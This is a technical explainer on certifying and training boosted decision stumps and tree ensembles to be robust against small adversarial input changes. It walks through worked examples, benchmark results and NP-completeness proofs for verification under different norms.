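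$$e^{a} + e^{c} + e^{-a} + e^{-c}.$$

The robust loss has a minimum of 4, at $a=c=0$, and is always above 4 when $a > c$. The best stump outputs zero everywhere, so a split at 0.5 does not reduce the robust loss.

At a threshold of 0.3, no point can change sides. The −1 point at 0.10 is alone on the left, and the other three points are on the right. The robust loss is

$$e^{a} + e^{c} + 2e^{-c}.$$

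The first term approaches zero as $a$ falls without limit. The sum of the other two is smallest at $c = \tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$, where it is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. If outputs are limited to between −1 and 1, $a$ can go no lower than −1 and the loss is about 3.20, still well below 4.

| Threshold between | Lowest possible robust loss |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.20 and 0.45 | 2.83 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 4 |
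| 0.55 and 0.80 | 2.83 |
| 0.80 and 1 | 4 |

The two good ranges are mirror images, and the algorithm would place the threshold in the middle of one of them, at 0.325 or 0.675. If the threshold is between 0.35 and 0.45, the −1 point at 0.45 can cross it, but this adds no error. The stump already misclassifies that point on the right side of the threshold, so moving it left would only help the defender.

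Without an attack, the robust stump misclassifies one of the four points and the ordinary stump misclassifies none. Under attack, the ordinary stump misclassifies two and the robust stump still misclassifies only one. No later stump can fully resolve the conflict between the two middle points, because an attacker can move both to 0.50, where any model must give them the same output and their losses add up to at least 2.

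### A cheaper bound on the loss

Andriushchenko and Hein also train stumps on a simpler, stump-wise loss, which finds the worst case of each stump separately and adds up the results. This can only overestimate the attacker's strength, so it gives an upper bound on the robust loss. They later use the same idea to derive their bound for trees.

The bound is loose for the staircase with steps at 0.55, 0.62 and 0.68. It treats each step separately, so the two negative steps contribute −2 each and the positive step contributes 0, for a total of −4. The true minimum is −2, because a value above 0.68 is also above 0.62 and so picks up the +3. The bound is exact whenever a single value of each feature is the worst for all of its stumps. It simplifies training because the earlier stumps together contribute one fixed number per point, so $h_l$ and $h_r$ are no longer needed.

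### Results on eight datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein tested both versions on three tabular datasets and five pairs of image classes. The image classes are two pairs of MNIST digits, sandals and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and two pairs of traffic signs (the 100 speed limit and roadworks, and the 30 and 70 speed limits). They chose the number of stumps, up to 300, using a held-out 20% of the training data. The table gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact robust test error, both in percent.

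| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary stumps | Chen and colleagues | Stump-wise loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 / 98.5 | 8.8 / 16.8 | 4.4 / 10.9 | 5.1 / 10.9 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 / 54.5 | 23.4 / 30.5 | 28.6 / 33.1 | 27.3 / 31.8 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 / 42.8 | 11.6 / 23.2 | 11.2 / 22.4 | 11.2 / 22.6 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 85.4 | 0.9 / 5.2 | 0.6 / 3.7 | 0.7 / 3.6 |
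| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 / 99.9 | 2.8 / 13.9 | 3.0 / 9.1 | 3.0 / 9.2 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 / 100 | 7.1 / 22.2 | 6.2 / 11.8 | 5.7 / 10.8 |
| Speed 100 vs roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 11.8 | 2.8 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 6.7 |
| Speed 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 11.3 / 53.7 | 12.7 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 26.9 | 12.9 / 27.6 |

Ordinary stumps are vulnerable to attack. On breast-cancer they misclassify 2.9% of the test points, but an attacker can raise this to 98.5%. Robust training reduces the error under attack to 10.9%. On MNIST 2 vs 6, it reduces the error under attack from 99.9% to about 9%.

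Both versions had lower robust error than the worst-case splits of Chen and colleagues on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was diabetes, which has only 154 test points, and the exact method and worst-case splits differed there by two points. Some of the improvements were also small, including less than one percentage point on cod-rna, although that test set is large. The clearest gains were on the pairs of image classes, where robust error on sandals vs sneakers fell from 22.2% to 10.8%. Minimising the exact robust loss does not guarantee lower robust error in this comparison, because the error is measured on test data and Chen and colleagues use a different loss.

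Andriushchenko and Hein also trained stumps on attack examples, which they generated by a random search over the corners of the l-infinity ball. The exact method had lower robust error on all eight datasets. The difference was about one percentage point on the traffic signs but 13 points on MNIST 2 vs 6, where the stumps trained on attack examples had a robust error of 22.5%.

Robust training raised the ordinary test error on every dataset. The increase was only 0.2 points on MNIST 1 vs 5, but on cod-rna the error more than doubled, from 4.7% to 11.2%. This happened even though Andriushchenko and Hein had chosen smaller radii than Chen and colleagues for diabetes and cod-rna, to keep the ordinary error of robust models close to normal. In the four-point example, too, gaining robustness by giving up the split at 0.5 meant misclassifying a point.

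The exact method's selected model had one stump on diabetes and two on breast-cancer, so these results come more from a well-placed threshold than from boosting. On the image pairs, the selected models had between 83 and 274 stumps. For the robust MNIST models, the smallest change that evades the model is usually just over 0.3, the radius used in training.

The exact loss had little advantage over the stump-wise one. It gave a lower robust error on four datasets, the stump-wise loss did so on three, and they tied on breast-cancer. Training with the stump-wise loss took about a quarter as long on average. For models trained on the stump-wise bound, the certified error equalled the true robust test error on all eight datasets. For ordinary stumps, the two differed by at most about two percentage points.

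More recent evidence is less favourable to boosted stumps. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several robust training methods, including this one, on six datasets of at most 10,000 points each. The radius for each dataset was set so that an attack would fool an ordinary random forest on about 10% of the points it classified correctly. Two kinds of random forest with robust splits were clearly the most accurate for their training time, both with and without an attack. However, models that did well for their training time typically took long to verify. Gerlach and colleagues verified all the models with the MILP, so their timings do not show how much faster the stump certificate would have been.

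## 2019: a bound for boosted trees and its test results

A stump tests one feature and adds a fixed amount to the total depending on the result. It cannot express a rule such as "a large transfer is suspicious if the account is new", which needs a tree that tests both the amount and the age of the account. Andriushchenko and Hein extended robust boosting to trees, but they had to train on a lower bound on the worst-case margin instead of its exact value.

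### One worst case per tree

The stump certificate works because the attacker can choose the value of each feature separately. In a tree, the best value for one feature depends on the others. For example, reducing the amount of a transfer doesn't help the attacker if the account is already old enough to pass. Different trees also combine the same features in different ways, so a change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt the attacker in another. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has $16^{100}$ combinations of leaves, and finding the worst one is NP-complete.

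A single tree is easy, since the attacker can only choose among its 16 leaves. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore bound the margin as they do in the stump-wise loss, with a separate worst case for each tree:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yf_t(x+\delta) \;=:\; \tilde G(x,y).$$

The right side is at most the left, because on the right side the attacker may use a different perturbation against each tree. A positive $\tilde G$ therefore certifies the point.

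The algorithm finds the reachable leaves by starting at the root of each tree and following both branches wherever the tested feature is within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. Otherwise, it follows the only possible branch. It visits each leaf at most once, so the time per point is at most proportional to the total number of leaves. Checking each test separately is enough under the l-infinity norm because the attacker can move all the features on a path at the same time. The inequality also holds for other norms, but the algorithm must then track the budget that the features share to find the reachable leaves.

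Two small trees show how pessimistic the bound can be. The input is (0.5, 0.5) with label +1, and the radius is 0.2. Both trees test whether feature 1 is at least 0.6 and, if so, whether feature 2 is at least 0.6.

| Region | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 below 0.6 | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| Feature 1 at least 0.6, feature 2 below 0.6 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Both features at least 0.6 | +2 | −1 | 1 |

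Each tree has a reachable leaf with output −1, so the bound is −2 and the point gets no certificate. But tree A outputs −1 only if feature 2 is below 0.6, and tree B only if feature 2 is at least 0.6, so no input makes both trees output −1. The true worst-case margin is 1, so the point is robust, and would remain so at any radius.

The verifier in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* avoids this error by merging trees into groups. With both trees in one group, it computes the exact margin of 1. The tree-wise bound is the version with a single tree in each group, which takes the least compute.

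The bound is exact if a single perturbation is the worst case for every tree, as in the three-stump example, where each stump splits on a different feature.

### Fitting a tree to the bound

Suppose boosting adds a new tree $f$ to the ensemble. The bound on the robust loss of training point $i$ is then

$$L\Big(\tilde G(x_i,y_i) + \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y_i f(x_i+\delta)\Big).$$

The term $\tilde G(x_i,y_i)$ depends only on the earlier trees, so it is constant for each point while boosting fits the new tree $f$. With the exponential loss, it becomes a weight of $e^{-\tilde G}$, so the points with the lowest bounds count most.

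Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so Andriushchenko and Hein grow trees greedily, as most tree algorithms do. At each node, they try every feature with the same kind of candidate thresholds as for stumps. They fit the outputs on the two sides to all training points that some allowed perturbation can bring to that node, so a point close to a threshold counts in both branches below it.

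Fitting the two outputs is simpler than in the exact method for stumps. If an attacker can move a point across the new threshold, the worse side for that point depends only on the sign of the step $w_r$. With a positive step, the output is higher on the right, so the attacker moves points labeled +1 to the left and points labeled −1 to the right. With a negative step, the attacker does the opposite. The algorithm solves the problem once for each sign and keeps the better solution.

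Once the sign of the step is fixed, each point's side is known, and the leaf rule of ordinary boosting gives the best outputs. If the resulting step has the opposite sign to the one assumed, the best step under that assumption is zero. In the earlier four-point dataset, a split at 0.5 with a positive step leaves one point of each class on each side, so both outputs are zero, as with the exact method.

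Greedy growth has a weakness that ordinary trees do not have. A point may be able to reach several nodes, but each node is fitted as if the attacker had no other choice. Suppose two points can reach the same node:

- The first has label +1 and weight 1, and cannot reach any other leaf.
- The second has label −1 and weight 3, and can also reach a leaf elsewhere in the tree with output +1.

If a new split changes the output for both points from 0 to −0.55, their combined loss at this node falls from 4 to 3.46. But the attacker can move the second point to the other leaf, where its loss is 8.15 before and after the split. The first point's loss rises from 1 to 1.73, so the split increases the total loss under attack from 9.15 to 9.89.

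Andriushchenko and Hein therefore prune each tree after growing it. They start at the leaves and remove splits according to the bound on the robust loss of the whole tree, so that the finished tree lowers this bound. Pruning can remove every split except the one at the root. Fitting the root split cannot cause this problem, because all training points pass through it. They report that pruning hardly ever removes all the other splits.

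Shrinkage, the common practice of adding only a fraction $\alpha$ of each new tree, preserves the guarantee. The bound on the loss is convex in the leaf values, so adding a fraction of the tree gives at least that fraction of the improvement. If the full tree would reduce the bound from 100 to 80, adding a fifth of it reduces the bound to 96 or less. The guarantee covers only the training loss, so it doesn't rule out overfitting.

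As with stumps, the computation needed for training grows with the square of the number of training points $n$, compared with $n \log n$ for XGBoost. For 60,000 points, $n^2$ is 3.6 billion and $n \log n$ is roughly one million, ignoring constant factors. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this increase relatively small for solving a much harder problem, and later algorithms reduced it.

### Results on eight binary datasets

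The tests used the same eight datasets as for stumps, with trees of depth 4. To get exact robust errors, Andriushchenko and Hein simplified the MILP so that the solver only had to decide whether any change within the radius flips the prediction, rather than find the smallest change that does. This was about a hundred times as fast on average. The table gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact robust test error, in percent. The certified error comes from applying the tree-wise bound to the bound-trained trees.

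| Dataset | Radius | Trained on the bound | Certified error | Worst-case splits | Trained on attacks | Ordinary trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 81.0 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 27.3 / 35.7 | 35.7 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 55.2 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 21.4 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 3.4 / 41.6 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 / 2.9 | 1.3 / 9.0 | 0.1 / 90.7 |
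| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 / 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.4 / 89.6 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 3.6 / 8.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 |
| Speed 100 vs roadworks | 8/255 | 2.6 / 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 0.9 / 6.0 |
| Speed 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 13.8 / 20.9 | 21.4 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 16.2 / 26.7 | 14.2 / 31.4 |

For ordinary trees on cod-rna, the table uses the exact value from the paper's comparison of tree depths. The main results list the error under attack, 37.6%.

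Training on the bound gave the lowest robust error on every dataset. On MNIST 2 vs 6, an attacker could raise the error of ordinary trees to 89.6%. Training on attacks reduced this to 15.1%, worst-case splits to 6.9%, and training on the bound to 3.8%. On speed 100 vs roadworks, the two older methods, training on attacks and worst-case splits, did worse than no robust training.

Trees also had lower robust error than the best robust stumps on seven datasets. On cod-rna, their ordinary error was also lower, at 6.9% compared with about 11%. The exception was diabetes, where stumps trained on the exact loss had a robust error of 31.8% and trees had 35.7%. Increasing the tree depth from 4 to 8 reduced the robust error on three datasets but raised it from 4.7% to 10.6% on speed 100 vs roadworks.

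### How close the bound is

For the bound-trained trees of depth 4, the certified error exceeds the exact robust error by at most half a percentage point. The certified error is also much faster to compute. On the whole cod-rna test set, the bound took 3.5 seconds and the solver took 32 minutes.

The bound is looser for trees that were not trained with it. For ordinary trees on MNIST 2 vs 6, it certifies none of the test points, although about 10% of them are robust. On the diabetes dataset, it overstates their robust error by 6.5 percentage points. Training with the bound evidently tends to produce ensembles for which it is accurate.

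The placement of the thresholds may explain this. On MNIST 2 vs 6, the bound-trained trees place almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and at a radius of 0.3 an attacker cannot move such a pixel across a threshold in that range. Most tests therefore have only one possible result, so the worst cases of different trees have few chances to contradict each other. Ordinary trees put most of their thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change to a pixel can cross them. Trees trained on attacks have many thresholds in the middle but quite a few near 0 or 1.

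This also makes MNIST an easy test for l-infinity robustness. A model that only distinguishes dark pixels from light ones is safe against most of the allowed changes. Tabular features are rarely so close to two-valued, so there may be no threshold that is far from nearly all the data.

### What eight datasets can show

Trees trained with the bound beat trees trained with worst-case splits on all eight datasets. If the methods were equally good and the datasets independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. The datasets are not fully independent, since two come from MNIST and two from the same collection of traffic signs, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

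The size of the advantage is less certain. On breast-cancer, the robust error is half as large, but the test set has only 137 examples and the difference is nine of them. On diabetes, the difference is seven examples out of 154. The gain of 2.9 percentage points on cod-rna is much firmer evidence because the test set is far larger.

Besides choosing splits differently, Andriushchenko and Hein used a different loss from Chen and colleagues and limited the leaf values, as they had with stumps. For worst-case splits, they took the shrinkage settings from the published code and tried fewer ensemble sizes, because checking each size required the slow solver.

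Such choices can affect results. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, found that researchers had often compared certified training methods for neural networks using poorly tuned settings. According to an earlier version, *CTBENCH* (2024), better settings raised one standard method's certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 from 52.9% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Several of the gains for trees are no larger than this 3.1-point increase.

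Only three of the eight datasets are tabular, and these have between eight and ten features each, so the results give little evidence of how the method performs on tables with hundreds of columns or many categorical features. The method also assumes continuous features. On the traffic sign images, Andriushchenko and Hein found that the trees rely on a few pixels and ignore almost the whole image, and they expect that shifting the signs by several pixels would ruin the models' performance. A certificate against small changes in brightness does not cover such a shift.

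### Ten classes and a comparison with neural networks

With more than two classes, Andriushchenko and Hein handle trees the same way as stumps. They train one ensemble per class to separate it from all the others (one-vs-all). The ensembles can train in parallel because each class has its own worst perturbation. To certify a point, they use the tree-wise bound to compare the correct class with each of the others, which takes nine checks for ten classes.

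They tested this on all ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trees were up to 30 levels deep on the first two datasets and up to 4 on CIFAR-10. The training data included copies of the images shifted by one pixel. The exact robust error was 12.5% on MNIST and 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 31.2% and 65.1% for the published models of Chen and colleagues. Part of this gap may come from depth, since those models used trees of depth 8.

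The bound is less accurate here than on the binary datasets. On its own, it certifies an error of 15.8% on MNIST and 25.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The lower figures required the solver, which took 5.5 days for MNIST, compared with 4.6 seconds for the bound.

Research on certified neural networks had no established tabular datasets in 2019, so Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with convolutional networks on image datasets. The trees did better than several of the networks. The main competing model was a network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. This network had a lower certified error than the trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets on which they were compared.

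Certified networks have improved since then. The table gives certified errors in percent, with exact values for the trees.

| Dataset | Radius | Trees, 2019 | Best network in the 2019 comparison | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.46 | 8.05 | 6.02 (2026) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.17 | 30.70 | 20.77 (2021) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.69 | 67.96 | 58.22 (2023) |

The MNIST figure comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). The method trains a network to learn from a second network that was trained on attacks, and uses IBP to keep the first network easy to certify. Its certified error on CIFAR-10 is 64.16%.

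The best CIFAR-10 results come from SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced it and reported a certified error of 59.61%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, reduced this to 58.22% by adding ten million generated images to the training data.

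The gap between the trees and neural networks is smallest on Fashion-MNIST. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) reports a certified error of 20.77% for its own network and lists 22.33% for one trained with IBP. The trees are within 2.4 percentage points of the first network and within one point of the second.

Andriushchenko and Hein concluded in 2019 that certified networks were so heavily constrained that they did no better than trees that use individual pixels. This no longer holds on CIFAR-10, where the networks' certified error is now 16 points lower than the trees'. But the comparison uses image datasets, on which tree ensembles are at a disadvantage, so it does not show which approach is better for tabular data.

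### Upper bounds against attacks

Andriushchenko and Hein argue against training boosted trees on attacks when a tight upper bound on the robust loss is available. Reducing an upper bound limits how high the loss can be. Attacks give only a lower bound, so the loss can remain high even when training reduces that bound.

In the paper's experiments, trees of depth 8 were trained on attacks to distinguish "speed 100" signs from "roadworks" signs. An attack raised their error to only 6.1%, but their exact robust error was 13.3%. For trees of the same depth trained with the bound, the two figures were 10.5% and 10.6%.

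The comparison is less conclusive about attack training in general. The random search had only ten steps, and a stronger attack might have produced better trees. The selected models were also small, with between one and 40 trees at depth 4, which means that adding more did not improve robustness on the validation data. Andriushchenko and Hein leave open whether attack training needs a better procedure or does not suit models built one weak learner at a time.

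Results for neural networks only partly support the argument. Melis and colleagues could not certify their attack-trained networks on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, an attack-trained network withstood a strong set of attacks on 42.0% of the images and classified 73.6% of unperturbed images correctly. The certified network trained with its help scored 36.7% and 53.7%. Attack training therefore has advantages for networks that it did not show for trees.

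The best certified networks now combine the two approaches. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that training only on upper bounds makes networks easy to certify but greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. Losses that mix an attack with an upper bound balance the two better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the combined method of Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of the images, compared with 56.0% for IBP alone. At the larger radii used for the trees, the difference was much smaller, with 35.8% against 35.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.0% against 93.8% on MNIST.

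Even if a bound is accurate for the finished model, it may have guided training poorly. Ensembles like the two-tree example are robust but get a low bound, so training avoids them, and some of them might have been more accurate. For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein could check whether this matters by also training on the exact loss, which brought almost no benefit. They had no computationally practical way to do the same for trees.

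A tighter bound might not help either. De Palma notes that the loosest bounds have worked best for training networks, because they vary more smoothly with the network's parameters. It is unclear whether the same holds for trees, since boosting chooses splits by search rather than by following a gradient.

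## 2020: why the method does not carry over to other norms

The exact certificate for stumps treats each feature separately, which works because an l-infinity attacker can make the worst move on every feature at once. In 2020, Wang and colleagues pointed out that the method does not extend directly to l1, l2 and other norms with a shared budget, since a move on one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. They also proved that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for these norms.

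### Dividing the budget between features

In the three-stump example, the thresholds are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.19 away. The margin is 3 and each flip lowers it by 2, so evasion takes two flips. The smallest evasion flips stumps 1 and 2, at a distance of 0.15 in l-infinity, 0.180 in l2, 0.25 in l1 and two features in l0.

The table shows what the attacker can do at a radius of 0.2. The last column shows the result of treating each feature separately, as the l-infinity certificate does.

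| Norm | Stumps the attacker can flip | True worst-case margin | Sum of separate worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | all three | −3 | −3 |
| l2 | 1 and 2 together, or any one | −1 | −3 |
| l1 | any one | 1 | −3 |

The point is robust in l1 but not in l2 or l-infinity. Analyzing each feature separately does not show this, because the attacker can cross any one threshold by using the whole budget on it. Crossing all three takes 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.44 in l1, more than twice the budget.

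A correct calculation has to divide the budget. Let $m_k(r)$ be the lowest contribution of feature $k$ to the margin when that feature can move by at most $r$. Going through the sorted thresholds still gives this number quickly. The worst-case margin is then

$$\min_{r_1^p+\dots+r_d^p \,\le\, \epsilon^p}\; \sum_{k=1}^{d} m_k(r_k).$$

Under l-infinity, every $r_k$ can equal $\epsilon$, so the attacker doesn't have to trade off perturbing one feature against perturbing another. Under l1 or l2, the attacker has to choose how much to perturb each feature, and the best amount for one depends on how much the attacker could gain by perturbing the others.

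An attack that first flips the stumps with the most damage per unit of distance can miss the worst case. Suppose the l1 radius is 0.20, the margin is 8, and three stumps each test a different feature.

| Stump | Distance to the threshold | Margin lost if it flips | Margin lost per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.09 | 5 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.09 | 5 | 0.56 |

Stump A has the best ratio, but flipping it leaves only 0.08 of the perturbation budget, which is not enough to flip B or C. The margin stays at 1, so the point looks robust. Flipping B and C instead uses 0.18 of the budget and brings the margin to −2, so a verifier that chose stumps by ratio would be unsound.

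### The knapsack problem in a stump ensemble

Choosing which stumps to flip is a version of the 0-1 knapsack problem. In the yes-or-no version, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some selection of items weighs at most $A$ and is worth at least $V$. This problem is NP-complete, and Wang and colleagues show that a fast exact verifier for stumps would solve it.

Their construction uses one feature and one stump per item. For $T$ items with weights $a_i$ and values $v_i$, take an input $x$ with label +1 and define the output of stump $i$ at an altered input $z$ as

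$$f_i(z) = \frac{V}{T} - v_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[z_i \ge x_i + a_i^{1/p}\big], \qquad \epsilon = A^{1/p}.$$

| Knapsack problem | Stump ensemble |
|---|---|
| Weight of an item | Distance to the threshold, to the power $p$ |
| Value of an item | Margin lost when the stump flips |
| Capacity $A$ | $\epsilon^p$ |
| Target value $V$ | Margin at the unaltered input |

At the unaltered input, the outputs add up to $V$. To flip a stump, the attacker must move its feature at least as far as the threshold. For a set of stumps, the $p$-th powers of these moves add up to at least the total weight of the corresponding items, with equality when each feature moves exactly to its threshold. Flipping the set lowers the margin to $V$ minus the total value of those items. An allowed perturbation can therefore bring the margin to zero or below exactly when some selection of items fits the capacity and reaches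 the target value.

The original proof excludes selections that use the whole capacity or exactly reach the target, because a stump flips only above its threshold and an evasion requires a negative margin. The version above includes these selections, because a stump flips as soon as the feature reaches the threshold and a margin of zero counts as a failure. For $p$ other than 1, the thresholds may involve roots that have no finite decimal form. If the weights are whole numbers, any selection that is too heavy exceeds the capacity by at least 1, so rounding the roots to enough digits does not change which selections fit.

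The problem is also in NP, because anyone can quickly check that a proposed perturbation is small enough and flips the prediction. Deciding whether such a perturbation exists is therefore NP-complete for every $p$ strictly between 0 and infinity.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives a second proof for l1. It starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of positive integers add up exactly to a target. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the construction has three features, all with the value 0.25. The stumps have thresholds at 3, 5 and 8, and each adds its threshold to the total when it flips. The prediction changes once the total reaches 11, and the attacker has an l1 budget of 11.

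Flipping the first and third stumps requires a perturbation of 2.75 + 7.75 = 10.5 and brings the total to exactly 11. A set of integers that adds up to 12 or more requires at least 12 − 0.75 = 11.25, which is over the budget, and a set that adds up to 10 or less does not change the prediction. An evasion therefore exists only if some of the integers add up to exactly 11. Starting each feature at 0.25 instead of 0 leaves slack in the budget, so it doesn't matter whether a stump flips at its threshold or just above it.

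These proofs concern the worst case, and many ensembles are much easier to check. In the three-stump example, all stumps have the same step, so the attacker flips the nearest ones first. The knapsack problem is hard only when the weights and values have many digits, because if the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can go through every possible total weight.

Tree ensembles are hard for a different reason. The 2016 proof by Kantchelian and colleagues uses only small numbers, since every threshold is 0.5 and no leaf value is larger than the number of clauses. It also does not depend on the norm, because finding any input with a positive sum is already NP-complete. Rounding the distances can therefore make the stump problem manageable, but it does not remove the difficulty of combining trees.

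### Why l0 is easy for stumps

Under l0, changing a feature uses one unit of the budget, no matter how far the feature moves. All items in the knapsack have the same weight, so the attacker does best by taking the most valuable ones.

For each feature, the verifier finds the value that lowers the margin most and records the reduction. It then sorts these reductions and subtracts the $k$ largest from the margin, where $k$ is the number of features the attacker may change. The result is the exact worst-case margin. Wang and colleagues put the running time at $O(T + d\log d)$, most of which is spent sorting the $d$ features.

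In the three-stump example, changing a feature can lower the margin by 2. The point is robust to any change in a single feature because the worst-case margin is still 1, but an attacker who can change two features can lower the margin to −1 and misclassify the point.

Placing thresholds far from the data does not protect against an l0 attacker, so l0 robustness requires that no small group of features contribute most of the margin.

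The fast method also requires every feature to cost the same to change. Kantchelian and colleagues allow a different cost for each feature in their mixed-integer program. This is realistic if, for example, a fraudster can change one field of an application for free but must pay for a forged document to change another. With such costs, the items have different weights again and verification becomes a knapsack problem, even though the attacker can still set a changed feature to any value.

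### Why a single tree is easy in every norm

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs, so verifying a single tree only requires the distance from the input to each box. Suppose a box restricts feature $k$ to values between $l_k$ and $u_k$. The smallest move that brings feature $k$ into this range has size

$$g_k = \max(l_k - x_k,\; 0,\; x_k - u_k).$$

If feature $k$ is already in the range, $g_k$ is zero. Otherwise, $g_k$ is the distance to the nearest end of the range. Moving each feature as little as possible minimises the total distance in any norm, so the nearest point of the box does not depend on the norm. Its distance is the chosen norm of $(g_1,\dots,g_d)$.

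In the three-stump example, stumps 1 and 2 have both flipped exactly when the input is in the box where feature 1 is at least 0.60 and feature 2 is at least 0.65. Reaching this box from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) requires moving the three features by 0.10, 0.15 and 0. In each norm, the size of this move is therefore the size of the smallest evasion.

The tree is robust at the point if every leaf that would give the wrong prediction is farther away than $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues had already shown in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that this check takes linear time under l-infinity, and Wang and colleagues extended it to the other norms. Some boxes exclude the values at one end of a range, so the attacker may be able to reach the leaf by moving arbitrarily close to the calculated distance, but not by moving exactly that distance. Treating such a leaf as reachable at exactly that distance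 is safe, since the only possible mistake is to reject a robust point.

In a single tree, the features also share a budget, but the attacker only has to choose a leaf, which determines how far each feature must move. Like a tree, an ensemble of $T$ stumps on different features divides the inputs into boxes, but there are $2^T$ of them. Three stumps make eight boxes, and 100 make about $10^{30}$.

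The table summarises how hard it is to verify one point exactly.

| Model | l-infinity | l0 | lp with $0<p<\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Stump ensemble | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(T+d\log d)$ | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For tree ensembles under l0, the hardness follows from the proof by Kantchelian and colleagues. If the budget equals the number of features, the attacker can choose any input, and the attacker's problem becomes the one they showed to be NP-complete.

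Calzavara and colleagues also state that the l0 problem is NP-hard for a restricted class of ensembles in which an attacker cannot affect two trees by changing the same feature. Their proof does not establish this, because it represents each integer $s$ by a tree with $s$ tests, which cannot be built in time polynomial in the number of digits of $s$. A 20-digit integer, for example, would need a tree with at least $10^{19}$ tests. Their own l0 algorithm suggests the opposite. It takes about one step per leaf for each unit of budget, and the budget never has to exceed the number of features, so it runs in polynomial time.

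Chen and colleagues showed that exact verification of a tree ensemble under l-infinity takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed. The same holds for the other norms, because the thresholds divide the input space into a grid and a verifier can compute the distance to every cell. This may be practical with two or three features, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features.

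### Leaves that overlap outside the ball

For tree ensembles, the shared budget causes a second problem. The verifier of Chen and colleagues merges trees into groups and looks for combinations of leaves that a single input can reach. It relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them have a point in common.

We can see why by taking one feature at a time. Each box allows an interval of values for that feature. The interval that starts last overlaps the interval that ends first, so it must start before that interval ends. Any value between the latest start and the earliest end lies in all the intervals.

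The l-infinity ball is also a box, so the same property applies to it. The verifier first discards every leaf whose box does not intersect the ball. If every two boxes in a combination of the remaining leaves overlap, some allowed perturbation reaches all of those leaves at once.

In two dimensions, the l1 ball is a diamond rather than a box, and its corners lie on the lines through its center along which only one feature changes. In the three-stump example, stump 1 flips where feature 1 is at least 0.60, and stump 2 flips where feature 2 is at least 0.65. These regions are at l1 distances of 0.10 and 0.15 from the input, so a ball of radius 0.2 reaches both. The regions overlap, but the nearest point of their overlap, (0.60, 0.65, 0.50), is at a distance of 0.25, so no allowed perturbation flips both stumps.

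Wang and colleagues solve this problem with an additional check. After finding leaves whose boxes overlap, the verifier computes the intersection of the boxes and its distance from the input. If that distance is greater than $\epsilon$, the verifier discards that combination of leaves. The check takes time proportional to the number of features.

Without this check, the verifier would still be sound, because including combinations that the attacker cannot reach can only reduce its lower bound on the margin. In the example, a verifier that groups all three stumps together would return −3 without the check and the exact value, 1, with it.

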